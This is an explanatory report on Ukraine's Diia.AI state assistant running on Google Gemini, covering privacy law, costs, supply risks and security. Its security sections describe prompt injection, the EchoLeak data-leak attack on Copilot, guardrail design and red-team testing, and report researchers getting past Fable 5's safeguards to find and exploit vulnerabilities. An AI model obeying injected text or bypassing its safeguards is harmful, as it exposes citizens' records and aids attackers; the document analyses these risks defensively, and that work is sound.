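Ukraine is not an EU member, so the GDPR is only a benchmark for most of what the ministry does at home. That benchmark is becoming more important because Ukraine has accepted the EU's data protection rules and promised to be ready to apply them when it joins.

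The GDPR can still apply directly to Google. It covers companies that process personal data in the context of the activities of an EU establishment, even if the people whose data is processed live elsewhere. If the ministry's contract is with Google's Irish cloud company, for example, that company would have a processor's duties under the GDPR for any personal data it receives, including duties on security and transfers out of the EU. Using a server in the EU isn't enough to bring the processing under this rule, which depends on whose activities the processing belongs to.

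The GDPR might also apply to the ministry when Ukrainians living in the EU use Diia, because it covers organisations outside the EU that offer services, including free ones, to people inside it. But EU regulators look for an intention to serve people in the EU, and the ministry could say that it serves Ukrainians wherever they are. An EU regulator would also find it very hard to enforce a decision against another country's ministry, because states generally have immunity for official acts.

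### The ministry's own guidance and the OECD's review

The ministry's advice to other AI developers sets a high standard. In June 2025 it published *Рекомендації з відповідальної розробки систем із використанням технологій штучного інтелекту*, voluntary recommendations that it wrote with CEDEM, lawyers' associations and others. In them, the ministry advises developers to assess how their systems affect human rights and to keep monitoring the systems after launch. The privacy chapter covers data inventories, privacy by design, impact assessments and privacy-protecting technologies.

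Under the recommendations, developers should remove or change every element of training data that could directly or indirectly identify someone, while keeping the data useful. The ministry says Diia.AI's requests aren't training data, so this standard doesn't strictly apply to them. But the standard requires more than replacing names and numbers with placeholders, and the ministry has not explained why live requests to a foreign model should need less protection.

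The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a review of Ukraine in 2026. Its chapter *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* praised the country's digital progress but found large gaps in AI oversight. Ukraine had no dedicated AI supervisor, no central register of government AI systems and no binding operational standards for public agencies that use high-risk AI. Public tenders did not include AI-specific clauses on ethics, transparency or risk. Such clauses might not have applied to Diia.AI anyway if Google supplied its cloud resources without a tender.

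The OECD's evidence ends in June 2025, three months before Diia.AI opened to the public, so it describes the conditions in which the ministry built the assistant. The OECD recommended an impact assessment before every public AI project. Like that recommendation, the ministry's April 2026 guidance on agents is not legally binding. Ukraine's planned AI law is meant to follow the EU's AI Act, under which a chatbot mainly has to make clear that it is an AI. The Act sets much heavier duties for systems that assess people's eligibility for benefits. Diia.AI could move closer to that category if the ministry carries out its plan for the assistant to suggest benefits based on register data.

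### Has anyone assessed Diia.AI?

There is no known published assessment of Diia.AI by the Ombudsman or a Ukrainian digital rights group. ZMINA, CEDEM and the Digital Security Lab have criticised the legal framework and discussed the future regulator, but not Diia.AI's handling of data. The complaint figures don't show how many cases, if any, concern Diia.

Some of the people best qualified to make an assessment also advise the ministry. CEDEM helped write the 2025 recommendations, and Avdieieva, a listed contributor, sits on the ministry's expert committee on AI. The ministry can therefore get informed criticism before it launches a service, but citizens can't see what the experts were shown or what they advised about Diia.AI.

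The ministry is not known to have publicly answered the questions about article 4, the cloud procedure or the duty to inform users about Google. Its general answer is that personal data stays inside Diia's perimeter. If that were true of every message, it would resolve most of the legal problems with Google's role, but the ministry would still have to tell users what it does with their chats.

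## How could attackers misuse the agent?

An attacker could try to manipulate Gemini into giving false answers or starting the wrong service. The possible harm depends mostly on the ordinary software around the model. If that software always uses the identity of the person who logged in, a manipulated model can mislead that person but can't fetch someone else's records. The ministry has reported many attempts to break the assistant but hasn't reported any test results, and no successful attack is publicly known. The most damaging known attack on Diia's services hit the state registers in December 2024, before the assistant existed.

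### The attacks on the portal

People started trying to "break" the assistant on the day it opened, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Borniakov said such attempts were "a very large part" of the portal's 6 million requests, though dev.ua's paraphrase, "the lion's share", suggests a majority. His team responded by adding protection that he called a "Hard Rail", probably meaning a guardrail. By May 2026, the attacks had subsided somewhat.

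The extra layer suggests that the team found its first protections too weak for public use. It is less clear how skilled the attackers were. Borniakov called the requests "phishing", but his examples ("Give me this", "Tell me about that") sound more like requests from curious users than from organised hackers. Portal users have to log in, so anyone who attacked the assistant did so under their own name or through someone else's account, which probably discouraged serious attackers.

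Borniakov didn't say whether any attempt worked. The lack of known successes is only mildly reassuring, because the ministry has little reason to publicise one and an attacker who found a valuable weakness would probably keep quiet.

### How the guardrail works

The team built its own guardrail after finding that off-the-shelf filters had too many limitations and having a large language model check every request cost too much. *Defence-in-Depth*, the abstract of a talk by Holomb, an engineer at the state enterprise behind Diia, describes a cascade in which small, fast classifiers handle most requests and a language model examines only those that need a closer look. This saves money, but the language model can't catch an attack that the classifiers have already let through.

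An internal "red team" attacked the assistant before and around its launch to find weaknesses. According to dev.ua's *Social engineering is more dangerous than DDoS* (2025), the team had 50,000 to 60,000 test messages, and testing took about four times as much effort as development. Ovcharenko said that very few people had experience testing AI assistants in Ukrainian, and that surzhyk, a mix of Ukrainian and Russian, made the work harder.

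The ministry hasn't said how many of the test messages were attacks or how many of those succeeded. Even if none of 50,000 randomly chosen attacks succeeded, testers could be only 95% confident that the success rate for similar attacks was below about 0.006%. At that upper limit, 6 million attacks would produce about 360 successes. Real attackers also change their approach when something fails, so a fixed set of messages can't fully represent them.

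### What is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Attackers can do this because the model receives both the operator's rules and the user's message as text, and has no completely reliable way to keep the two apart. The model has to interpret the message, whereas conventional software can treat it purely as data.

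In a direct attack, the user types the manipulative text. In an indirect attack, someone hides it in a document, web page or email that the model will later read on another person's behalf. *Prompt Injection Protection in AI Extensions*, documentation from the software company DevExpress, describes the common defence of adding protective instructions to every request. The model still has to interpret those instructions, so they make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

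*AI v kibernetski varnosti* (Gabor, 2026) uses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, as an example of how AI systems give attackers a new target. Researchers had shown that an email could make Copilot leak data from the recipient's files without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack was dangerous because Copilot could read both messages from strangers and private documents.

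If Diia.AI works as described, Gemini reads only the user's messages and texts that the ministry controls, which makes the agent less exposed to indirect attacks. Attackers would have more opportunities if Diia let users upload documents or sent register entries written by other people, such as company names, to Gemini.

The damage also depends on what the agent is allowed to do, because a manipulated model can start any action that its connected software permits. *Delegate the routine to AI*, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's summary of its April 2026 guidance, recommends giving an agent only the data it needs for a task and keeping a "kill switch" for autonomous agents.

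### What could go wrong in each service?

The main question for the app's three services is whether ordinary code or the model decides whose record Diia fetches:

| Service | If code uses the logged-in user's identity | If the model chooses the record |
|---|---|---|
| Adult residence certificate | The user gets a wrong explanation or a certificate they didn't want | An attacker could get a stranger's registered address |
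| Child residence certificate | A parent gets a certificate for the wrong one of their own children | An attacker could find out where another family's child is registered |
| Traffic fines | The chat describes a fine wrongly or shows a false payment link | An attacker could see a stranger's violations |

The published accounts suggest the safer design in the middle column, because Diia identifies the logged-in user and parents select a child from a list. But the ministry hasn't described the check that links a register query to the user. That check should also confirm that the selected child is the parent's, rather than rely on the list shown on the screen.

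In the less safe design, the guardrail would be the only protection, and attackers could keep trying to get past it. If it blocked 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They could then repeat the successful method with other names. During a war, the home addresses of soldiers and officials would be especially valuable. A correctly written identity check would refuse all of these attempts, no matter how many the attacker made.

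An identity check doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the victim's account. Even without the assistant, the attacker could order most of the same documents from Diia's ordinary menus. The assistant adds a risk because its chat history is saved on the portal, and the victim may have described an illness, a debt or a family problem there.

A manipulated assistant could also do harm without revealing any data. An attacker could get it to make a false statement about mobilisation or evacuation, then share a screenshot that looks like official advice. A real screenshot would be harder for the ministry to deny than the fake ones propagandists can already make.

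### A false payment link

Of the three services, only fines involve a payment by the user. If ordinary code creates the fine notice and its payment link, Gemini can't alter them. Gemini could still write a false link in its own replies unless Diia blocks links to unapproved addresses. The ministry hasn't explained how the app creates or checks links.

Even if Gemini could write false links, an attacker would have trouble using them against someone else. A false link produced by manipulating the attacker's own chat would appear only on the attacker's screen. To reach a victim, the attacker would need to get text into the victim's chat or change a source the assistant relies on.

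Imitating Diia is easier. In June 2026, the ministry blocked a site with a similar address and design that urged visitors to download a fake Diia app, which would have given criminals remote access to the visitors' data, according to HiTech.Expert's *Мінцифра заблокувала сайт-клон, який копіював Дію* (2026). Criminals could copy the fine notices in the same way, without involving Gemini. People who are used to paying fines through a link in Diia's chat may be more likely to trust a fake notice in a messaging app.

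At present, the citizen can check the payee before paying. Kyslyi's plan to pay fines of up to 500 hryvnias (about $11) automatically would remove this check. The sum is small, but an error affecting many users could be expensive. To prevent theft, ordinary code would have to set the recipient and confirm that the fine exists.

### The December 2024 attack on the registers

Attackers have already disrupted Diia without using the app. On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack hit the registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice. RBC-Ukraine (2024) reported that about 60 registers were still offline the next day and more than 20 Diia services were unavailable, including business registration and online marriage applications. The prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Diia itself had not suffered and had disconnected from the registers as soon as officials detected the attack.

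Officials said the attackers had prepared for months, and Ukraine's security service suggested that Russian military intelligence might be responsible, according to Kyiv Independent's *Full restoration of state registries expected within weeks*. The attackers claimed to have deleted the data and its backups abroad. Justice Minister Olha Stefanishyna later said that no citizens' data had been lost, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*.

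The government promised to restore the registers within two weeks, but recovery took longer. The Justice Ministry restored three notarial registers on 30 December and reopened the civil registry on 4 January, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register* (2025). By 6 January, 18 days after the attack, the Diia portal could again provide extracts on where children live, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Diia restores 4 more services after cyberattack on registries* (2025). By 31 January, six weeks after the attack, Ukrainians could again use Diia to claim compensation for damaged or destroyed homes, according to Ombudsman of Ukraine's *Реєстр збитків для України (RD4U) відновив свою роботу* (2025).

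A similar attack today would probably stop Diia.AI from issuing at least the child residence certificate. Gemini could still explain the service, but neither Gemini nor a model on the ministry's own servers could produce a certificate without the register.

### The alleged leak of September 2025

The other major incident is a supposed theft of Diia's user data. In September 2025, the hacker Andriy Baranovich, known as Sean Townsend, wrote on Facebook about a leak from Diia. Oleksandr Fedienko, a member of parliament, reported finding an archive labeled as a 2025 database of Diia users. The archive contained millions of records, according to Glavnoe's *Ukraine's Digital Ministry Denies "Diia Data Leak"* (2025).

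The ministry denied that the files came from Diia. Its investigators concluded that someone had combined old leaks from commercial sources with invented records to make the leaks look new. According to dev.ua's *This is a typical black market practice*, the ministry repeated that Diia doesn't store personal data, and Balashov pointed out that anyone could inspect the code the ministry had published in March 2024. Public code helps show how a system is designed, but outsiders can't tell from it alone what is running on the ministry's servers or what the logs there contain.

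Most of the outside experts in dev.ua's *Experts are wondering why the database, which was supposedly merged with Diia* also doubted that Diia was the source. Serhiy Kharyuk, founder of the security company AmonSul, thought the archive was probably a compilation, though some of its data might be real. George Paparyga of the Cyberwar Research Institute pointed out that the files included mail.ru and rambler.ru addresses on accounts supposedly registered in 2023 and 2024, but Diia doesn't accept addresses from those Russian email services.

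Paparyga also said that the archive had been online since the summer. Diia.AI opened to the public in September, so the files can't have come from public use of the assistant. But the assistant has since added saved chat histories to the data that thieves could steal from Diia.

### Which of these risks does Gemini change?

Using Gemini makes little difference to fake websites, stolen accounts or attacks on registers. Fedorov said in September 2025 that social engineering, or tricking people into giving access, was the biggest threat. Attackers were trying to reach the administrators of important state systems by hacking their relatives' phones and email accounts. An administrator's account could be far more useful to an attacker than a manipulated chat, because it might let them change the service itself.

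Attackers also use their own AI. Balashov said in October 2026 that Diia's security centre could tell with almost complete certainty that some attacks had involved AI, according to Korrespondent.net's *ИИ уже помогает хакерам атаковать Украину* (2026). Replacing Gemini in Diia wouldn't stop such attacks. In InternetUA's *В Україні щороку фіксують близько 2-3 тисяч кібератак на цифрові системи* (2026), Ferchuk said that Ukraine's public and private systems face 2,000 to 3,000 cyberattacks a year and acknowledged that some might succeed.

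Prompt injection is a new risk for Diia, but any language model is vulnerable to it, so moving to a self-hosted one wouldn't remove the risk. The move might help attackers if the model's parameters were public, since they could practise attacks on their own copy. But with Gemini, the ministry can't inspect the model's parameters and needs to repeat its security tests whenever it moves to a new version.

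### Have outsiders tested Diia.AI?

There is no known published penetration test, bug bounty result or security certificate specific to Diia.AI. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a system. In a bug bounty, the owner pays outside researchers for the weaknesses they find.

Diia's earlier bug bounties took place before the app had an AI assistant. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2020) reported on one that ran from 8 to 15 December 2020 with 83 invited researchers. The ministry later offered a total of 1 million hryvnias (nearly $37,000 at the time), according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine launches bug bounty program to find vulnerabilities in Diia App*. Fedorov said in 2025 that the ministry constantly ran bug bounties, but he gave no results and didn't say whether they included the assistant. Yegor Aushev, head of the security company CyberUnit.Tech, said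 during the leak dispute that he couldn't judge Diia's security because he had seen no reports on how the ministry found and fixed weaknesses.

The government has since created a legal basis for permanent bug bounties on state systems, as dev.ua's *Interaction with "white hackers" moves from the "gray zone"* reported. Researchers outside a bounty programme may also look for weaknesses if they don't interfere with the system or exploit what they find, and they must report a discovery within 24 hours. The ban on exploiting weaknesses makes chatbots hard to test, because a researcher often can't confirm a prompt injection without making it work once. The written terms of a Diia.AI bounty could allow such tests on invented accounts.

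In February 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation described Gemini as "certified to the highest security standards", without naming the standards. Certificates for a cloud platform typically cover how the provider protects its data centres, controls staff access and responds to incidents. They don't cover the software a customer builds on the platform. Google's certificates could remain valid even if Diia's masking failed or its code fetched the wrong person's record. Only a test of the ministry's own system could show whether the masking and record retrieval work.

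## What happens if Google or the US government cuts off access?

If Diia.AI lost Gemini tomorrow, the chat would stop working, but Ukrainians could still order certificates and pay fines through Diia's ordinary menus, so most would lose only convenience. The loss would be much more serious if the chat became the main way to reach government services, as officials hope. A US government order is one of the least likely ways for Diia.AI to lose Gemini. Google retires each version of Gemini after about a year, and it could also stop supplying free tokens, though the ministry could probably afford to pay for them.

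### The ministry's argument for control

In July 2026 Kyslyi told Marchandon and Lo Nostro that Ukraine would favour AI systems it can run on its own servers. The policy aims to keep government services, businesses and the military from depending on models that a provider can restrict or switch off. The main models from Anthropic and OpenAI don't meet this criterion, and neither does Gemini, which helps explain why he called it "interim".

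Kyslyi said there were "no restrictions" on vendors that let Ukraine run their models on its own infrastructure, so a developer's nationality doesn't rule it out. By this logic, an American model that Ukraine has downloaded is safer than a European one it can reach only over the network, although the American developer or the US government can still withhold later versions. Reuters reported on the day of the interview that China was considering curbs on its top models, which dominate the open-source market.

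Kyslyi also called the model "essentially a commodity". This partly weakens the case against Gemini, because if models are interchangeable, a ministry that loses one can switch to another. Switching would help in a dispute with Google alone, but much less if the US government restricted several American providers at once. Kyslyi pointed to a recent US order as proof that AI sovereignty was "a necessity".

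### The US order to Anthropic

The American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

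The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said several less capable models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

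| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government issues the order, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

Customers who used Fable 5 through Google's, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud got a promise to restore access "as quickly as possible" but no firm date.

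Under the government's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

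The order was separate from Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) noted that the department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March. That dispute is about the US military's own suppliers and didn't cause foreign customers to lose Fable 5, so it is much less relevant to Ukraine.

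### Would a similar order affect Diia.AI?

The order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Diia.AI sends requests to Gemini automatically, and the firm warned that such controls can also cover software that does this.

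Better identity checks at Anthropic wouldn't have helped Ukraine. Verifying nationality could have let Americans keep using the models, but a Ukrainian ministry serving Ukrainian citizens would still have lost access.

But the US government targeted only models with unusually strong hacking abilities. It did not target Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was far more capable than an assistant needs to be to find the right certificate. The ministry has said Diia.AI uses Gemini Flash, a faster and cheaper line than Google's most capable models, so a similar order probably would not affect it. An order aimed at Ukraine itself could affect Diia.AI regardless of the model's abilities, but there is no sign that Washington has considered one for AI services.

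The rules for new models are less settled. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request in June, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the regulatory environment as "ad hoc". A restriction on only new models could still eventually affect Diia.AI, because Google keeps retiring old ones.

### Five ways to lose access

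Neither Google nor the ministry has published an estimate of these risks, so the likelihoods below are judgements.

| Cause | Likelihood | Effect on a citizen | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government order | Low for a Flash model | The chat stops, possibly without notice | Switch to a model the order doesn't cover, or wait |
| Google suspends the service | Low | The chat stops | Settle the dispute or change provider |
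| Google retires the model version | Certain, usually after 12 to 16 months | None if the ministry switches in time; otherwise errors | Switch to a newer version and test it |
| Free tokens end | Fairly likely at some point | None if the ministry pays; otherwise the chat stops or has usage limits | Pay or negotiate a new grant |
| Connection fails | Near certain for short failures, low for long ones | The chat is down, usually for minutes or hours | Wait, or use a backup model |

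Google has little reason to suspend Diia.AI. Its executives promote the assistant as a showcase, and cutting off a government at war would alarm its other public-sector customers. The most plausible trigger is abuse by Diia's users. Since Google probably sees all of Diia's traffic as one customer's, a wave of attacks could make the ministry's whole account look suspicious. Cloud contracts commonly let providers suspend accounts for abuse, but it isn't known how much warning Google would have to give the ministry.

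Engineers could connect Diia.AI to a new model quickly, but changing provider would take longer because they would also have to check that the model understands Ukrainian requests, picks the right service, copies placeholders correctly and resists manipulation. The tens of thousands of test messages they have from the launch would help. The switch would be much faster if they kept a second model tested and ready.

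### The retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash

Google has probably already retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model the portal assistant used in 2025. In late May 2026, Google Cloud still listed its retirement date as 1 June 2026. Google permanently deactivates retired models, and software that requests one typically gets a 404 ("not found") error.

The portal assistant was still running in July, when the ministry added voice. Unless Google postponed the retirement at the last minute, the ministry must have switched to another version by then. It would have had to do this deliberately, because although Google offers short model names that update automatically, the one for 2.0 Flash pointed only to the version Google was about to retire.

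Google blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it, which in this case meant from about 1 May. The app version launched on 14 May, so it probably used a newer model from the start, unless it shared the portal's existing access.

Google sometimes postpones a model's retirement. In March Google Cloud planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 June 2026, but by late May it had changed the date to "not before October 16, 2026". Customers have less certainty with newer models. In March Google's policy was to give stable versions a retirement date, typically at release. By May it was announcing the date only once the next stable version was out, so Gemini 3.5 Flash, released that month, had none.

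A model's retirement is easy to plan for, and citizens shouldn't notice it if the ministry does its job. But after that, the ministry can't keep using a version it has tested thoroughly and trusts. With a downloaded model, it could decide when to upgrade.

If the US government restricted Google's new models, the ministry could at first keep using its current one. The ministry would have a problem only if Google retired that model before it could offer an unrestricted replacement. Google would probably postpone the retirement, since many other foreign customers would have the same problem.

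### What are the free tokens worth?

At list prices, the tokens Google provides for free would probably cost between tens of thousands of dollars and about $900,000 a year.

The estimate depends on how much text each message involves. A citizen's question may be only 30 tokens long, but the material that Diia sends with it is probably much longer. Suppose that each message requires 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, including any reasoning the model does before it answers. The cost of a message is then:

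cost = (5,000 × input price + 500 × output price) / 1,000,000

As of late November 2026, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash on servers in a chosen region at $1.65 per million input tokens and $9.90 per million output tokens. At these prices, a message would cost about 1.3 cents. Keeping requests in the EU this way costs 10% more than using Google's global endpoint.

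The number of messages is also uncertain. The portal received 2 million in about nine months, or 5.7 per user. The app had just over 1 million people in active dialogue after nine weeks. If they also sent 5.7 messages each in those nine weeks and kept up that pace, the app would receive about 33 million a year. With the portal's 2.7 million a year, the total would be about 36 million.

| Model | Cost per message | Portal's first 2 million messages | 36 million messages a year |
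|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.22 cents | $4,400 | $79,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.32 cents | $26,400 | $475,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 2.48 cents | $49,500 | $891,000 |

The annual total may be too high, because many people try a new service once and don't come back. In the portal's first two weeks, users sent an average of only 3.2 messages each, based on figures from the Ministry of Digital Transformation. But voice and new services could increase use, and a single message may require several calls to Gemini.

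Even $475,000 a year is only about 2 cents for each of Diia's 24 million users. The ministry could probably find that much, although it might have to limit use while it arranged the money. The free tokens therefore create only a weak dependence. They may still influence the ministry's choices, because any alternative looks expensive next to a free model, and self-hosting would mean paying for servers from the first day.

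If the ministry paid for Gemini, zero data retention would also raise its bill, because one of the steps needed is turning off caching. Google charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. If 4,000 of the 5,000 input tokens were standard instructions in the cache, the annual bill for Gemini 3.5 Flash would fall from $475,000 to about $261,000. Without caching, the ministry would therefore pay around $214,000 more a year.

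### A broken connection

Diia.AI needs working links between the user, Diia's servers, Google and, for documents, the state registers. In June 2025 a faulty change at Google disrupted its cloud services around the world for several hours. A similar failure today could stop the chat for everyone, even if Diia's own systems were working.

Russian attacks on power plants and cables are more likely to affect the Ukrainian end of the connection. If Ukraine lost its internet links abroad, people inside the country might still reach Diia and its menus but not Gemini. If Diia's servers lost power, Gemini would keep running in the EU, but nobody could use it through Diia. A self-hosted model in Ukraine would not depend on links abroad, but it would need electricity and a safe building of its own.

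Diia could handle short Gemini outages without any language model. If Gemini didn't respond within a few seconds, the chat could show buttons for the three app services and a link to the menu. The ministry hasn't said what users see when Gemini is unavailable.

### Are the menus a real fallback?

The available evidence suggests that people can get certificates through Diia without the AI assistant. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine reported that people requested a quarter of all income certificates through the AI chat on release day. The other three quarters must have come through Diia's ordinary form, even though the assistant was getting a lot of publicity that day. When the app version launched, the ministry said that people no longer needed to look for the residence certificate in the menu, which implies that it was there.

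Few people depended on the chat by July 2026. About a million people, or about 4% of Diia's users, were in active dialogue with it, and the rest presumably managed without it.

Losing the chat would most affect people who don't know which service they need or who struggle with menus, including some older and disabled people. They would have to call support or ask a relative. Other services might fail at the same time, because in October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine planned to use Gemini for AI tools in its school app, Mriia, and on its education platform, Diia.Osvita.

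A cutoff would do more harm if the chat became the only way to reach government services. Borniakov said at the app's launch that the assistant was "no longer just a menu search" and that services would become "invisible". Koval told WIRED Greece in September 2026 that people would no longer have to understand how the state works to get a service from it. Neither said that the ministry would remove the menus, and it has no known plan to do so. But the menus can also gradually become less useful if developers stop updating them or release new services only in the chat.

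The main concern is the services the ministry is planning. Someone who had told Diia to pay small fines automatically might not notice that the payments had stopped and could miss a deadline. The ministry could avoid this by keeping Gemini out of the payment process, since ordinary code can follow a rule such as "pay any fine up to 500 hryvnias". Ordinary code can also check whether a student qualifies for a benefit, if the rules are clear.

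The ministry could test its fallback by switching off Gemini in a trial copy of Diia and asking people to complete every service. This would show which services people can't complete without Gemini.

### Foreign clouds in 2022 and the American pause in 2025

Ukraine has good reasons to trust foreign clouds. Before the full-scale invasion, it kept most state data on servers inside the country. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a government data centre. By then Ukraine had moved much of its data abroad. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices into the country, and by the end of 2022 had helped move more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data from government bodies, universities and companies. Amazon and Microsoft provided much of their help for free.

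In those first days the government also closed its registers to protect the data. Koval recalled that Diia could no longer show ordinary digital passports, just as people fleeing without papers faced constant identity checks. Her team added eDocument, a temporary ID with the holder's passport details and tax number. Losing the registers did far more harm than losing a chat assistant would, yet the ministry found a simpler substitute within days.

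The argument against relying on American help is based on what happened in March 2025. After a public row between Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy at the White House, the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing. It also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images from the American company Maxar, supplied through a US government programme. Washington lifted the pause about a week later, on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed at talks in Saudi Arabia to a proposed 30-day ceasefire.

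The pause is in some ways a closer parallel for Ukraine than the Anthropic order, because Washington was pressuring Ukraine specifically and cut off a private company's product that Ukrainian forces used every day. But the US government was paying for the images and could stop sharing them. Google supplies Gemini directly to the ministry, so Washington would need a legal order or Google's cooperation to stop it. Cutting off a chat assistant for residence certificates would also give Washington much less leverage than cutting off military intelligence.

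Storing data abroad and using a foreign model create different kinds of dependence, so the success of 2022 doesn't settle the question of Gemini. Ukraine can keep copies of a register with several providers and lose only one copy if a provider cuts it off, but it can't copy Gemini. If Ukraine instead ran a downloaded model on servers in more than one country, a missile or a single provider's decision would be less likely to stop the service, although Ukraine would still depend on whoever owned the servers abroad.

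## Can Ukraine replace Gemini with a model it runs itself?

Ukraine could probably run Diia.AI's current services on its own model, because picking the right service and explaining public rules don't require one of the strongest models. It can't yet use Siaivo, the national model, because the first release has slipped from December 2025 to January 2027. The ministry has set no date for moving Diia.AI off Gemini. A self-hosted model would keep citizens' requests away from Google, but Ukraine would still need American chips and probably still build on models that Google develops.

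### What is Siaivo?

Kyivstar is making Siaivo ("radiance") by adapting a model from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, to Ukrainian. Under a memorandum from June 2025, Kyivstar hires the engineers, develops the model and pays for it, while the ministry coordinates experts, prepares data and sets ethical rules, according to Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026). Fedorov said in dev.ua's *The most important part of the work is underway* that Kyivstar will then hand the model over to the state. After that, the developers plan to publish the base version and the Ukrainian datasets they created for it, InternetUA reported in August.

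The ministry and Kyivstar chose Gemma 3 in December 2025. They cited its balance between performance and the computing power it needs, and its earlier use as the base for two Ukrainian models, Lapa and MamayLM. Gemma 3 also supports about 140 languages and can take in 128,000 tokens at once, according to razomua.media's *Google's Gemma 3 to serve as the foundation for a Ukrainian LLM*. The choice was partly political. Kyivstar said that choosing Google strengthened ties between Ukraine and the United States, and Borniakov said that Ukraine had rejected the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, according to Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025).

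Reuters' sources said Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral were also under consideration. Neither the ministry nor Kyivstar is known to have published test results showing why Gemma beat Mistral's models or GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS mostly on English text, which would have been a disadvantage.

The training data comes from about 90 institutions, including archives, universities, publishers and media companies. The state archives alone have supplied more than 10 terabytes, some of it still on paper or in scans. A scanned page takes up far more space than the text on it, so the text alone would take up less. For comparison, MamayLM's developers adapted Gemma with 81 billion tokens, which would fit in about half a terabyte as plain text. The harder part is getting permission to use the material and turning it into clean text.

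Some of the training data creates its own privacy risk because it comes from court registries and records of Russian actions during the war, which can name victims and witnesses. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and once the developers publish Siaivo, anyone will be able to try to extract them. The team has had to build a system to anonymise the data, according to Ukrainian Wall's *Український ШІ «Сяйво» знову відкладають* (2026). Any names it misses will be much harder to remove than a message sent to Google, because the developers cannot delete copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

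### How do engineers adapt Gemma to Ukrainian?

Adapting Gemma costs far less than training a new model from scratch, because Gemma can already handle some Ukrainian and answer questions on a wide range of subjects. The work usually has three stages.

The first is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into the pieces a model reads. Tokenizers designed mainly for English cut Ukrainian words into many small pieces, so the same request takes longer to process and costs more. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) replaced the tokenizer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with one that covers Ukrainian better. The average amount of text per token rose from 2.98 to 4.44, so a 1,000-token text would take about 670 tokens, and the model ran almost 50% faster. But changing the tokenizer requires some retraining, because the model has to learn what the new pieces mean.

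Engineers then train the model further on large amounts of Ukrainian text, which improves its grammar and knowledge of Ukraine. They usually mix in some English so that the model doesn't lose other abilities.

The last stage is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Without it, a model tends to continue a user's text instead of answering. *MamayLM v1.0* describes how the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT carried out these last two stages for its model, MamayLM. INSAIT tuned separate versions on English and Ukrainian examples, then merged their parameters into one model. For Diia.AI, the examples would also have to teach the model to return a service's name in a fixed format and to copy placeholders exactly.

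### Why has the release date kept moving?

| Date of announcement | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First version by December 2025 | Collecting data took longer than planned |
| January 2026 | Beta test in spring 2026 | The team was still working on a small trial model |
| March 2026 | Open beta at the end of spring | Only a closed test of the small model took place |
| June 2026 | Large model by mid-November 2026 | In August the ministry gave a later date |
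| August 2026 | Test version by the end of December, public access in January 2027 | Ferchuk repeated the January target in October |

The target release date slipped by 13 months in the 14 months after the memorandum, so the release got only about a month closer. The January target has not changed since last August.

The ministry attributed the first delay mainly to problems getting data. In dev.ua's *The start of the national LLM is being slowed down*, Borniakov said that a state body can't legally just take texts that belong to someone else, and that much of the archive material needs digitising. According to Ukrainian Wall, few people in Ukraine had trained large language models, so Kyivstar had to retrain engineers from related fields and bring in consultants.

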